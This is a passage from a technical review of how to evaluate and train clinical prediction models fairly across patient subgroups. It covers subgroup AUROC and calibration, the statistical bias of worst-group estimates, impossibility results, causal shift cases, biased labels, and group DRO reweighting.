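| Skin cancer, age | AUROC | Under 50 | 0.942 (–) | 0.949 |
| | Calibration test | Some ages, unidentified | – | – |

In all three models with results by race, the group with the worst AUROC is not the group with the worst calibration. Some of these rankings are uncertain. Only 348 of the intensive care patients were Hispanic or Latino, and the interval for their AUROC contains the AUROC of every other racial group. The low AUROC of the oldest patients is much more certain, because in both hospital models their interval lies entirely below the overall interval.

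### Gap, ratio or worst value

Measuring a disparity as a difference or as a ratio can change which group is worst. In the intensive-care audit, the "Other or Unknown" group had the largest calibration gap in percentage points, with an average score 3.0 points, or about a fifth, too low. Patients in the less common units had the largest relative gap, with an average score of 4.6%, nearly twice their death rate of 2.4%. Ratios of AUROC are harder to interpret because chance is 0.5, not zero. The oldest Stanford patients have 82% of the AUROC of those aged 30 to 44, but only 59% of the margin above chance.

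A more basic problem with using the gap as a target is that a model can close it without helping anyone, as in the earlier example where random errors in the scores made three groups equal. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. As they describe, a developer can equalise a metric by improving it for the group that does badly or degrading it for the group that does well, and methods that enforce parity usually do some of both.

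Preserving accuracy can favor closing a gap by finding fewer cancers in the better-served group. Suppose a screening model finds 90 of the 100 cancers in one group and 70 of the 100 in another, and people near the threshold have a 10% risk. To find 20 more cancers in the second group, the clinic would have to flag about 200 more people, 180 of them healthy. It could instead stop flagging about 200 people in the first group, which would miss 20 more cancers but avoid 180 false alarms. Either change closes the gap, but the first lowers overall accuracy and the second raises it. A method that enforces equal detection rates while keeping accuracy as high as possible would therefore flag fewer people in the first group, even though this misses 20 more cancers.

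The gap between subgroups can reveal little about how well a model performs for the worst-served group. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares methods for reducing differences by age and sex, using the median over 15 findings. With the original model, the worse-served sex had an AUROC of 0.760 and the gap was 0.031. Another method had a slightly smaller gap, 0.030, but a lower AUROC for the worse-served sex, 0.749. Across six methods, the worst-case AUROC differed significantly (p = 5 × 10⁻²⁷) but the spread of subgroup AUROCs did not (p = 0.32), so the spread gave almost no basis for choosing a method.

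Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do not benefit the disadvantaged group. Their objection does not cover moving scarce scans from one group to another, as in the lung cancer example, because somebody gains. When nobody gains, they argue, levelling down needlessly harms people in fields such as medicine, where good performance is valuable in itself. It also conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that require enough for everyone. They propose to "level up" instead by setting a minimum performance for every group, for example that the model must find at least 85% of cancers in each.

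A worst-case standard is similar, since harming only the better-served groups cannot improve it. But it depends only on the worst-off group, so a tiny gain there would count as an improvement even if other groups lost a lot, as long as they stayed above the worst. Matos and colleagues advise caution with one such measure, the share of the worst group's cases that the model detects. A fixed minimum avoids that trade-off but does not reflect differences above the minimum. Matos and colleagues point out that models degrade after deployment, and that a group that gained least at the start may be the first to suffer. The gap is therefore still worth monitoring after every group has passed the minimum.

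### Why the worst of several estimates looks too bad

Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.80 in each of five groups, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02. Some estimates will be high and some low by chance, and the worst-case value is by definition the lowest. For five normally distributed estimates, the lowest is on average 1.163 standard errors below the truth:

Expected minimum = 0.80 − 1.163 × 0.02 ≈ 0.777

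The highest is too high by the same amount, so the expected gap is about 0.047, although the true gap is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of this kind, including the gap, the ratio, and the variance across groups, and found that all six exaggerated the true differences. In a simulation, they split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear less fair by language than by age only because the data contain more languages (40) than age bands (15).

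Resampling the patients does not remove this bias. Pfohl and colleagues identify the worst group again in each of their 1,000 resamples, which properly reflects the uncertainty about which group is worst. But each resample adds noise to what is already in the data. In the five-group example, this increases the standard error by a factor of √2, so the average worst value across resamples is about 0.767, even further from 0.80. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that a model served equally well and computed a 95% interval for the variance across groups. The ordinary resampling interval contained the true value, zero, in none of 1,000 runs.

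Their remedy is to subtract the expected noise:

Corrected variance = observed variance − average of the squared standard errors

For resampled data, the correction subtracts about twice as much because the noise enters twice. With this correction, the intervals contained the true variance in 93% to nearly 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. On a census dataset, a model that predicts income seemed to find high earners at different rates across age and racial groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

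The same subtraction, with standard errors taken from the published intervals, lowers the standard deviation of AUROC at Stanford from about 0.018 to 0.009 across the five racial and ethnic groups, but only from 0.061 to 0.057 across the six age bands. Noise would produce most of the apparent variation by race and ethnicity, but the variation by age is almost entirely real.

Resampling is more reliable for comparing two models on the same patients, because both worst-case values are biased in the same direction and by similar amounts. Pfohl and colleagues use it this way. They also suggest sample splitting, in which an analyst finds the worst group in one half of the test set and measures its performance in the other half. In the five-group example, the second measurement would average 0.80, though with a larger standard error because each half has fewer patients.

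### How many events a subgroup needs

For a rare outcome, the precision of AUROC depends mostly on the number of patients who have it. The Stanford test set contained about 560 deaths among White patients, with an AUROC interval 0.03 wide, and 41 among Black patients, with an interval 0.10 wide. Halving the width takes about four times as many deaths. To narrow the interval for Black patients to 0.04, the team would need roughly 250 deaths, or about six times as many Black patients in the test set.

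Roy and colleagues found the same dependence in their synthetic data, which covered 15 patient attributes. They counted how often each attribute showed a significant difference in error rates. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the difference, but 0.78 with its size relative to the smallest difference detectable in the data. If a small group shows no significant disparity, it may only be because the group had too few cases to detect one.

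An auditor can require a minimum number of events before a group may count as the worst. This prevents a handful of deaths from deciding the result, but Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalise already disadvantaged people. It is better to report such a group with its wide interval, mark the result as undecided and collect more data. Pfohl and colleagues also mention estimating performance in small groups with a statistical model that uses data from the other groups.

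Matos and colleagues note that an 80-year-old Black woman may face disadvantages that separate checks of age, race and sex do not reveal. But checking combinations of attributes makes the shortage much worse. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) explains, and some soon contain too few people to measure. Six age bands, two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups make 60 combinations, 12 of them for Black patients. The 41 deaths among Black patients in the Stanford test set would average 3.4 per combination.

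The bias of the worst-case value also grows. If each of the five groups with a true AUROC of 0.80 is split into 12 equal parts, the standard error rises from 0.02 to about 0.07, and the lowest of the 60 estimates would average roughly 0.64. Reporting that figure would suggest a severe disparity in a model that performs equally well in every group. A short list of combinations chosen in advance on clinical grounds keeps the number of subgroups manageable but misses problems that nobody suspected.

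Comparing each group with a fixed minimum makes better use of the intervals. Suppose a hospital required an AUROC of at least 0.76 in every group. At Stanford, all the racial and ethnic groups would pass, since none of their intervals reaches below 0.77. The youngest and oldest patients both have an estimate of 0.73. The interval for the oldest ends at 0.75, so the model would fall short of the minimum for them. The interval for the youngest runs from 0.64 to 0.80, so the hospital would need more data to decide. It would also have to ask whether any model could reach 0.76 for the oldest patients with these records.

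## Why the best possible model still scores unequally across groups

A model can reach an AUROC of 0.76 for Stanford's oldest patients only if their records contain enough information about who will die. The best possible model gives each patient the true probability of the outcome given their records. Even this model usually performs better in some subgroups than in others, because the outcome is rarer or easier to predict in some of them. An auditor who finds a gap therefore has to ask how much of it would remain even with the best possible model.

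### Metrics that move with the outcome rate

Suppose a forecaster knows only a group's outcome rate, π, and gives every patient that score. The log-loss is

−[π · ln π + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π)]

In the Stanford cohort that Pfohl and colleagues studied, the death rate was 0.6% at ages 30 to 44 and 4.1% at ages 75 to 89. Predicting each group's death rate for all of its patients, with no further modeling, gives log-losses of 0.037 and 0.170.

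A model that uses the patients' records lowers both figures, but it would have to remove 78% of the older band's log-loss to bring it down to 0.037. In the earlier three-group example, group A's scores were exactly right and had an AUROC of 0.734, about the same as the older band's, yet they removed only 15% of the group's log-loss (from 0.500 to 0.423). Almost any model will therefore have a higher log-loss in the older band, whether or not its predictions for those patients could improve. For this reason, one of the training methods that Pfohl and colleagues tested subtracts each group's rate-only log-loss from the model's log-loss for that group.

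The Brier score has the same problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that a patient with true risk q contributes q − q² on average even when the predicted risk is exactly q. An error in the predicted risk adds only the square of that error. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone in two groups, and the true risk is 20% for everyone in one group and 10% for everyone in the other. The expected Brier score is 0.16 in the first group, where the predictions are perfect, and 0.10 in the second, where they are twice the true risk. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population.

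The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also rises with the outcome rate, but a higher AUPRC is better. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. If a model ranks patients at random, its precision at every threshold is about equal to the outcome rate, and so is its AUPRC.

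*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) reports both metrics for a model that predicts unplanned cardiac admission or death within two years of a visit. The model was built for cardiology clinics in Amsterdam, where only researchers can see its scores so far. The last column below is the Brier score from predicting the group's outcome rate for every patient in the group.

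| Patients | Outcome rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score | Rate-only Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe kidney disease | 42% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Diabetes | 28% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Aged 70 and over | 25% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| All patients | 17% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Patients with severe kidney disease have the worst Brier score and the best AUPRC, mostly because so many of them have the outcome. Compared with a forecast based only on the outcome rate, the model lowers the Brier score by about 18% for these patients and 15% overall, so this comparison doesn't suggest that the model serves them badly. Selder and colleagues warn against interpreting the differences in Brier score as miscalibration. However, they assessed calibration only in the whole cohort, so the model's predictions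 could still be miscalibrated for kidney patients.

*Early Prediction of Cardiogenic Shock Using Machine Learning* reports an AUPRC of 0.57 for 247 patients with recent heart failure and 0.32 for all 23,315 patients, and concludes that the model deserves more trust in heart failure. This is a mistake because AUPRC tends to rise with the outcome rate, and 29% of the heart failure patients had the outcome, against 4% overall. Their AUROC was lower (0.81 against 0.87). An alert for a heart failure patient is more likely to be right, but the model is worse at separating the heart failure patients who will have the outcome from those who won't.

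### What happens when developers optimise AUPRC

The choice between AUROC and AUPRC also affects which model a developer ends up with. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two metrics in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of FPR(t)/F(t)

The averages run over the scores t of the patients who have the outcome. FPR(t) is the share of patients without the outcome who score t or higher, and F(t) is the share of all patients who score t or higher. Dividing by F(t) makes errors near the top of the ranking count more, because few patients score that high.

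If a model ranks four patients from highest to lowest score and only the second and fourth have the outcome, its AUROC is 0.25 and its AUPRC is 0.50. Swapping the top two patients or the bottom two corrects one ranking error and raises AUROC to 0.50. But AUPRC rises to 0.75 after the top swap and only to 0.58 after the bottom swap.

If the model is calibrated in a group where the outcome is rare, most of that group's patients have low scores, and most of the model's errors in that group occur at low scores. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the group's outcome rate falls towards zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be to the ranking of two patients from the other group. A developer who optimises AUPRC will then improve the model mainly for the group with the higher outcome rate.

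They tested this on simulated groups with outcome rates of 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly made the change that most improved AUROC, the AUROCs of both groups rose together. When they did the same with AUPRC, the higher-rate group's AUROC rose much more, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the lower-rate group's AUROC fell. The size of the effect in that version is unreliable because each group had only 100 patients, so only about one patient in the lower-rate group had the outcome.

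On four real datasets, each split by sex and by race, results were mixed where the groups had similar outcome rates. AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more as the gap in rates grew (rank correlation 0.905). The effects were mild, but the rates differed much less than in the simulation. The proof also assumes perfect calibration in the lower-rate group, which real models don't have.

Selder and colleagues tuned their model on a combination of AUROC and AUPRC, which gave extra weight to ordering the patients at highest risk, who are more likely to have kidney disease or heart failure. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for settings where several groups share a scarce resource. They reserve AUPRC for cases where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for drug trials.

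### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The earlier discussion of calibration noted that a model cannot be calibrated in every group and also satisfy separation if outcome rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a stronger version, which requires only the average scores to match. Let y be the average score of patients who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of patients with the outcome, so

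(1 − π) · x + π · y = π

Let x be the average score of patients without the outcome and y the average score of patients with it. If the model is calibrated, x = (1 − y)/4 in a group with an outcome rate of 20% and x = (1 − y)/9 in a group with a rate of 10%. If patients with the outcome average 40% in both groups, those without it must average 15% in the higher-rate group and 6.7% in the lower-rate group. Both equations hold for the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. Groups with equal outcome rates can also share the same x and y, because their equations are identical. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a model is nearly calibrated in each group and x and y are nearly equal across groups, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal outcome rates.

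Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for decisions at a threshold:

False positive rate = π/(1 − π) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

PPV (precision) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and FNR is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, and the model has a PPV of 40% and an FNR of 40% in both. In the group with 200 cases, it flags 300 patients, 180 of them wrongly, so 22.5% of the 800 patients without the outcome get a false alarm. In the group with 100 cases, it flags 150 patients, 90 of them wrongly, so 10% of the 900 patients without the outcome get a false alarm.

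Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and miss rates are equal across the two groups, the formula gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A developer can equalise error rates only by giving up something else, which in the earlier experiment with the Pooled Cohort Equations meant worse calibration. Neither proof rules out equal AUROCs.

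### Four ways in which groups can differ

An unequal result does not show why the groups differ. In their 2025 paper on disaggregated evaluations, Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to describe four simple cases. A single arrow means one thing causes another. The paper does not treat group membership itself as a cause, so a double arrow connects the group with something that varies between groups because of an unmeasured factor.

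| Case | Diagram |
| --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | group ↔ features → outcome |
| Outcome shift | features → outcome ↔ group |
| Label shift | group ↔ outcome → features |
| Presentation shift | outcome → features ↔ group |

In **covariate shift**, the groups have different mixes of features, but patients with the same features have the same risk in either group. Suppose group D has the same two kinds of patient as group A, at 5% and 35% risk, but 90% of its patients are at the lower risk, compared with half of A's. One model can give every patient in both groups the correct risk. That model looks better in D than in A on log-loss (0.243 vs. 0.423), but worse on AUROC (0.683 vs. 0.734) and on net benefit at a 20% threshold (0.019 vs. 0.094).

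In **outcome shift**, the features have the same distribution in both groups, but patients with identical features have different risks depending on their group. The earlier diabetes example included such a difference, because Asian patients had a higher risk than white patients of the same age and body mass index. A model without group as an input gives patients with identical features the same averaged score, which is too low for one group and too high for the other.

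In **label shift**, a disease is more common in one group, but ill patients look the same in both groups, and so do healthy ones. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and two equally large groups have disease rates of 20% and 5%. A positive result means a 69% risk in the higher-rate group and a 32% risk in the lower-rate group. A model that ignores group membership predicts a 56% risk for everyone with a positive result, so its error rates are equal across groups but it is miscalibrated in each. A model that uses group membership predicts the correct risks, but a healthy person with a false positive result is given a 69% risk in one group and a 32% risk in the other.

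In **presentation shift**, the disease is equally common in both groups but affects the features differently. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, half of each group has the outcome. The mean of the only feature differs between patients with and without the outcome by 2 in the first group and by 1 in the second. The highest AUROC any model can reach works out to 0.92 in the first group and 0.76 in the second.

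The table shows which property the best possible model is guaranteed to have in each case. "Shared curve" means sufficiency, where the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

| Case | Model without the group | Model with the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | Shared curve | Shared curve |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Shared curve |
| Label shift | Separation | Shared curve |
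| Presentation shift | Neither | Shared curve |

None of these properties guarantees equal performance. Every metric would be equal if scores and outcomes had the same joint distribution in both groups, but in each case the groups differ in their features, their outcomes or the relationship between the two. Some metrics can still be equal. In the label shift example, both models have an AUROC of 0.90 in each group, but log-loss and net benefit differ between groups.

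Including group membership as a feature makes no difference to the best possible model under covariate shift, and very little if the other features already reveal each patient's group. Otherwise, it improves the best possible model. This is an argument for including it when the aim is accurate risk estimates for everyone, even though it can widen the gap in error rates.

### Controlled evaluation

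The earlier check that reweights the whole population to match a subgroup's scores is one form of what Pfohl and colleagues call controlled evaluation. It tests whether a known difference between groups explains a gap in performance, and the analyst can match the features or the outcomes instead of the scores. If V is the variable that the analyst matches to group a, M_a is the metric in the reweighted population and T_a is the group's difference from it:

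M_a = Σ wᵢ · m(sᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = P(group a | vᵢ)

T_a = (average of m in group a) − M_a

m is the metric for one patient, such as that patient's log-loss, and the sums run over all patients. The weight is the probability that a patient with value vᵢ belongs to group a, which the analyst estimates with a separate model. If T_a is zero, V explains the gap.

Groups A and D have 1,000 patients each. The log-loss is 0.333 over all 2,000 patients and 0.243 in D. D has 900 of the 1,400 lower-risk patients and 100 of the 600 higher-risk patients, so each lower-risk patient gets a weight of 0.64 and each higher-risk patient gets 0.17. The weighted log-loss is 0.243, the same as D's, so T is zero and the whole gap comes from the mix of patients.

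The right control depends on the case.

| Case | Controls that explain the gap, model without the group | Controls that explain the gap, best model with the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | Features (or scores, if it is the best possible model) | Features or scores |
| Label shift | Outcome | Scores |
| Outcome or presentation shift | None | Scores |

The simulations, each with 50,000 training and 20,000 test patients, generally matched this table. Adding the group to the model improved log-loss and net benefit overall and within subgroups, except under covariate shift or when the feature nearly revealed the group. AUROC did not fall. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so looking at only one could have made a better model seem worse. The method relies on good probability estimates, which were easy to get here because the simulated models had a single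 feature and plenty of data.

The team also tried the test on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, grouped by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether a worker earned more than $50,000, and the other whether a low-income person had public health insurance. Outcome rates varied widely across groups. Half of White workers but only a fifth of Hispanic workers earned more than $50,000, while public insurance covered 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people in the data.

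When predicting income, adding race and ethnicity to the model helped little, and differences in features explained more of the performance gaps than they did for public insurance. When predicting public insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in features generally did not explain the gaps. So people with the same recorded features had different chances of having public insurance depending on their race or ethnicity. The census data cannot be used to determine why, because nobody knows the true causal diagram.

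When a group makes up most of the data, the reweighted population consists mainly of that group's own members, so T_a will be small even if the model treats the group very differently from everyone else.

### When a badly fitted model passes

A model can have a zero T_a and still be poor. Suppose a model reverses the true risks in A and D, scoring lower-risk patients at 35% and higher-risk patients at 5%. D's log-loss rises to 0.524, more than twice the best possible value. The weighted population's log-loss is also 0.524, so T is still zero.

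Pfohl and colleagues point out that controlling for features cannot separate poor fit from a real difference in the patients. If a training set contains few patients of a certain kind and most of them belong to one group, the model may predict badly for them and so perform worse on that group. The test would attribute the gap to the group's mix of patients, although more data might fix it. Controlling for scores can also miss poor fit, since a model that gives everyone uninformative scores can still have the same curve for every group.

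The census data may include a case like this. For income, the scores of the small "Other" group, with 8,910 people, did not match the shared curve. Adding race and ethnicity to the model did not correct this, but training separate models did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the model fit this group poorly because the group made up a small share of the data. An analyst can look for such problems by training a model on the group alone and comparing it with the shared model on the same patients, although a small group may have too few patients to train a good model.

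### Biased labels and missing patients

All these comparisons assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters and that the records represent the patients the model will be used for. If either assumption is false, a model can score perfectly on every metric and still mispredict the outcome that matters for those patients.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm is meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicts health care costs. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm underestimates their needs.

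Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

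An auditor who checked the scores only against costs could have found them accurate in both groups. A controlled evaluation would not have helped, because it would also have used costs as the outcome. The team could detect the problem only because it had a second measure of need. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

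Missing patients cause a similar problem if the chance of being in the data depends on the outcome. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. A model that fits these data perfectly would give a person with a true risk of 20% a score of about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. These scores are calibrated within the data, so no test on the same records would detect the error. If inclusion depends only on features or group membership, and the model uses both, the scores stay correct for everyone.

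The Amsterdam model could have a bias of this kind. Selder and colleagues counted admissions only to wards at their own two hospital sites, and acknowledge that they missed some admissions elsewhere. If one subgroup goes to other hospitals more often, its recorded outcome rate will be too low, and a model trained on those records will underestimate its members' risk. Detecting this requires data from outside the hospital, which the team had for deaths because it linked its patients to municipal registries.

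## Robust training built around a chosen metric

Part of the gap between two groups would remain even with the best possible model. Where a real model falls short of that, pooled training may be partly to blame. It minimises the average log-loss over all patients, which is also a weighted average over groups:

Average log-loss = Σ p_k · L_k

L_k is the average log-loss in group k, and its weight p_k is the group's share of the patients. In the Stanford cohort, the weight is 0.525 for White patients and 0.039 for Black patients, however badly the model performs for either group. A change that lowers log-loss by 0.001 for White patients therefore improves the overall average even if it raises log-loss by 0.013 for Black patients.

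An objective that protects the worst-off group minimises the largest group loss instead of the average:

minimise over models: max(L_1, …, L_K)

This is equivalent to a problem with adjustable group weights λ_k, which are never negative and add up to 1:

minimise over models: [maximum over λ of Σ λ_k · L_k]

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the worst group. The two problems therefore have the same solution, but the weighted version is better suited to the small updates used to train a neural network.

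### Group DRO in two steps

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) published an algorithm for this problem that alternates between two steps on each training batch.

1. Update the weights. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · L_k), then divide by the sum of the results, so that the weights again add up to 1:

   λ_k ← λ_k · exp(η · L_k) / Σ_j λ_j · exp(η · L_j)

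2. Update the model. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the model slightly to reduce Σ λ_k · L_k.

The constant η sets how fast the weights change. In one step, the ratio of group a's weight to group b's changes by a factor of exp(η · (L_a − L_b)), which depends only on the difference between their losses. These factors multiply across steps, so a group whose loss stays higher than the others' keeps gaining weight.

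The denominator has to include the old weights λ_j. Pfohl and colleagues leave them out of the printed formula in both the preprint and the journal version. With three groups that start with equal weights, that formula gives a total weight of 1/3 after one step and about 1/9 after two, so the loss the model trains on would soon approach zero. This is probably a misprint, because the algorithm they cite divides by the correct sum.

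Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as log-loss is for logistic regression, the worst-group loss of the model averaged over its training steps approaches the lowest achievable value. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover neural networks.

They tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue works for most training examples. In the first, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The second task was recognising blond hair, which is rare among the men in a set of celebrity photographs. The third was judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" and "nothing" are a misleading clue. The table gives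 each method's accuracy in its worst group after tuning.

| Task | Pooled training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with pooled training. It also worked poorly unless the network was prevented from memorising the training data. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, and the training loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. With standard settings, group DRO and pooled training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group on the blond hair task. With a penalty on large parameters a thousand times stronger than usual, which stopped the network from memorising the photographs, group DRO reached 86.7% and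 pooled training 37.8%.

Each of these groups combines the clue with the correct answer, such as "waterbird, on land", and the team chose them because it expected pooled training to fail there. Age bands and racial groups may not contain a misleading clue, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what to expect for patients.

### Corrections for group size and outcome rate

Training loss can be a poor guide to which group is worst off. One reason is that a model overfits small groups more. In one version of the bird experiment, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a correction c_k to each group's loss:

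c_k = C / √n_k

Here n_k is the number of training examples in the group, and the developer chooses C by trial. In the bird task the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) still uses the correction, with C set to 5.

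Pfohl and colleagues put the correction c_k in the weight update and tried two new versions of it, C/p_k, which favours small groups, and C · √p_k, which favours large ones. As printed, C/p_k is far stronger than the original correction. On the Stanford training set with C = 1, the original is about 0.010 larger for Black patients than for White patients, while C/p_k is 24 larger. Even at C = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, the difference for C/p_k is 0.24, compared with an overall log-loss of 0.090 for the model. The weight would therefore move to Black patients, the smallest group, almost regardless of how well the model performed for them.

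Another correction accounts for the outcome rate by subtracting the rate-only log-loss described earlier from each group's loss. Pfohl and colleagues call the result the marginal-baselined loss. It removes the extra weight that the oldest Stanford patients get from their high death rate, but it does not identify the group that the model fails. Groups A and D both had perfectly accurate scores in the discussion of covariate shift. Their log-losses are 0.423 and 0.243, so uncorrected group DRO would favour A. After the correction the values are −0.077 and −0.036, so it would favour D, because D's patients are more alike and their scores therefore improve less on the outcome rate alone.

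The log-loss of the best possible model for each group would be a better baseline, but nobody knows that value in advance. Pfohl and colleagues mention earlier work by Oren and others that uses an estimate of it.

### Replacing the loss with a chosen metric

These corrections still start from log-loss. Pfohl and colleagues also propose a more flexible objective, in which a developer can measure how badly a group is doing with any metric g:

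λ_k ← λ_k · exp(η · g_k) / Σ_j λ_j · exp(η · g_j)

The metric must be larger when performance is worse, so for AUROC, g_k is 1 − AUROC in group k. The model update still reduces the weighted log-loss.

This works because the model update needs a slope, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss, while the weight update needs only the metric's value. The weight update can therefore use AUROC or net benefit, neither of which has a useful slope. AUROC, for example, changes only when two patients swap places in the risk ranking.

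In the earlier three-group example, 1 − AUROC is 0.266 in groups A and C and 0.422 in B. With equal starting weights and η = 1, the update multiplies the weights of A and C by exp(0.266) = 1.304 and the weight of B by exp(0.422) = 1.525, so B's new weight is 1.525/(1.304 + 1.525 + 1.304) = 0.369. The table gives the weights under four rules after one step and after 20 steps with the model held fixed. For net benefit, g is minus the net benefit at a threshold of 20%.

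| Metric in the weight update | A, B, C after 1 step | A, B, C after 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − AUROC | 0.316, **0.369**, 0.316 | 0.040, **0.919**, 0.040 |
| ACE | 0.322, 0.322, **0.356** | 0.106, 0.106, **0.787** |
| Log-loss | 0.320, **0.343**, 0.336 | 0.130, **0.524**, 0.346 |
| Minus net benefit | 0.316, 0.337, **0.347** | 0.091, 0.317, **0.592** |

The weights barely change after one step, but after 20 steps most of the weight is on the group that scores worst on the chosen metric. Group size and outcome rate don't affect the weights here, because both are the same in all three groups.

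### Two steps that no longer share an objective

In ordinary group DRO, the weight update raises the same function that the model update lowers, and the convergence proof depends on this. When the weight update uses AUROC and the model update uses log-loss, they no longer optimize the same function, so the proof does not apply. Pfohl and colleagues claim no convergence guarantee and describe AUROC as "only a heuristic" for comparing groups.

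Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, studied this kind of mismatch in classifiers trained under constraints with no usable gradient, such as a legal requirement on the share of positive decisions that go to a minority. Like Pfohl and colleagues, they use a smooth substitute in the model update and the true quantity in the weight update. They prove that a version of this method works, but it updates the weights differently and produces a random choice among several models, which would be hard to justify to a patient. The substitute must also never be smaller than the true quantity. *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (2019) reports a convergence proof for a related method.

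Log-loss meets that last condition for calibration but not for AUROC. A group's log-loss is always at least as large as its ACE, if the ACE uses the true calibration curve. But if 2% of a group have the outcome and every patient gets a score of 2%, log-loss is 0.098 and 1 − AUROC is 0.5. So this kind of proof would not apply directly to the AUROC version. For the calibration version, the guarantee would be weak, because it would bound the worst ACE by a log-loss, and in the three-group example the worst log-loss cannot go below 0.493.

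### Weight on a group that cannot improve

Group B has the lowest AUROC, but its scores already equal the true risks given the model's inputs. Extra training weight cannot raise its AUROC, so B remains the worst group and gains more weight at every step.

This weighting may do little harm if the model can tell the groups apart and has plenty of data. Log-loss is lowest at the true probabilities, so a model that predicts them minimises the weighted loss whatever the weights are. The weighting can do a lot of harm to a simpler model. Suppose a model does not know patients' groups and gives one score to everyone who looks lower-risk and another to everyone who looks higher-risk. With equal weights, training sets these scores to the average true risks, 8.3% and 31.7%. With the weights from 20 steps of the AUROC rule, it sets them to 14.2% and 25.8%.

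| | AUROC in A | AUROC in B | ACE in A | ACE in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.734 | 0.578 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| After 20 steps of the AUROC rule | 0.734 | 0.578 | 0.092 | 0.008 |

The order of the scores is the same, so no AUROC changes. The rule does not measure calibration, but it has improved calibration in B and nearly tripled the calibration error in A. The error has also nearly tripled in C, because C's true risks are the same as A's.

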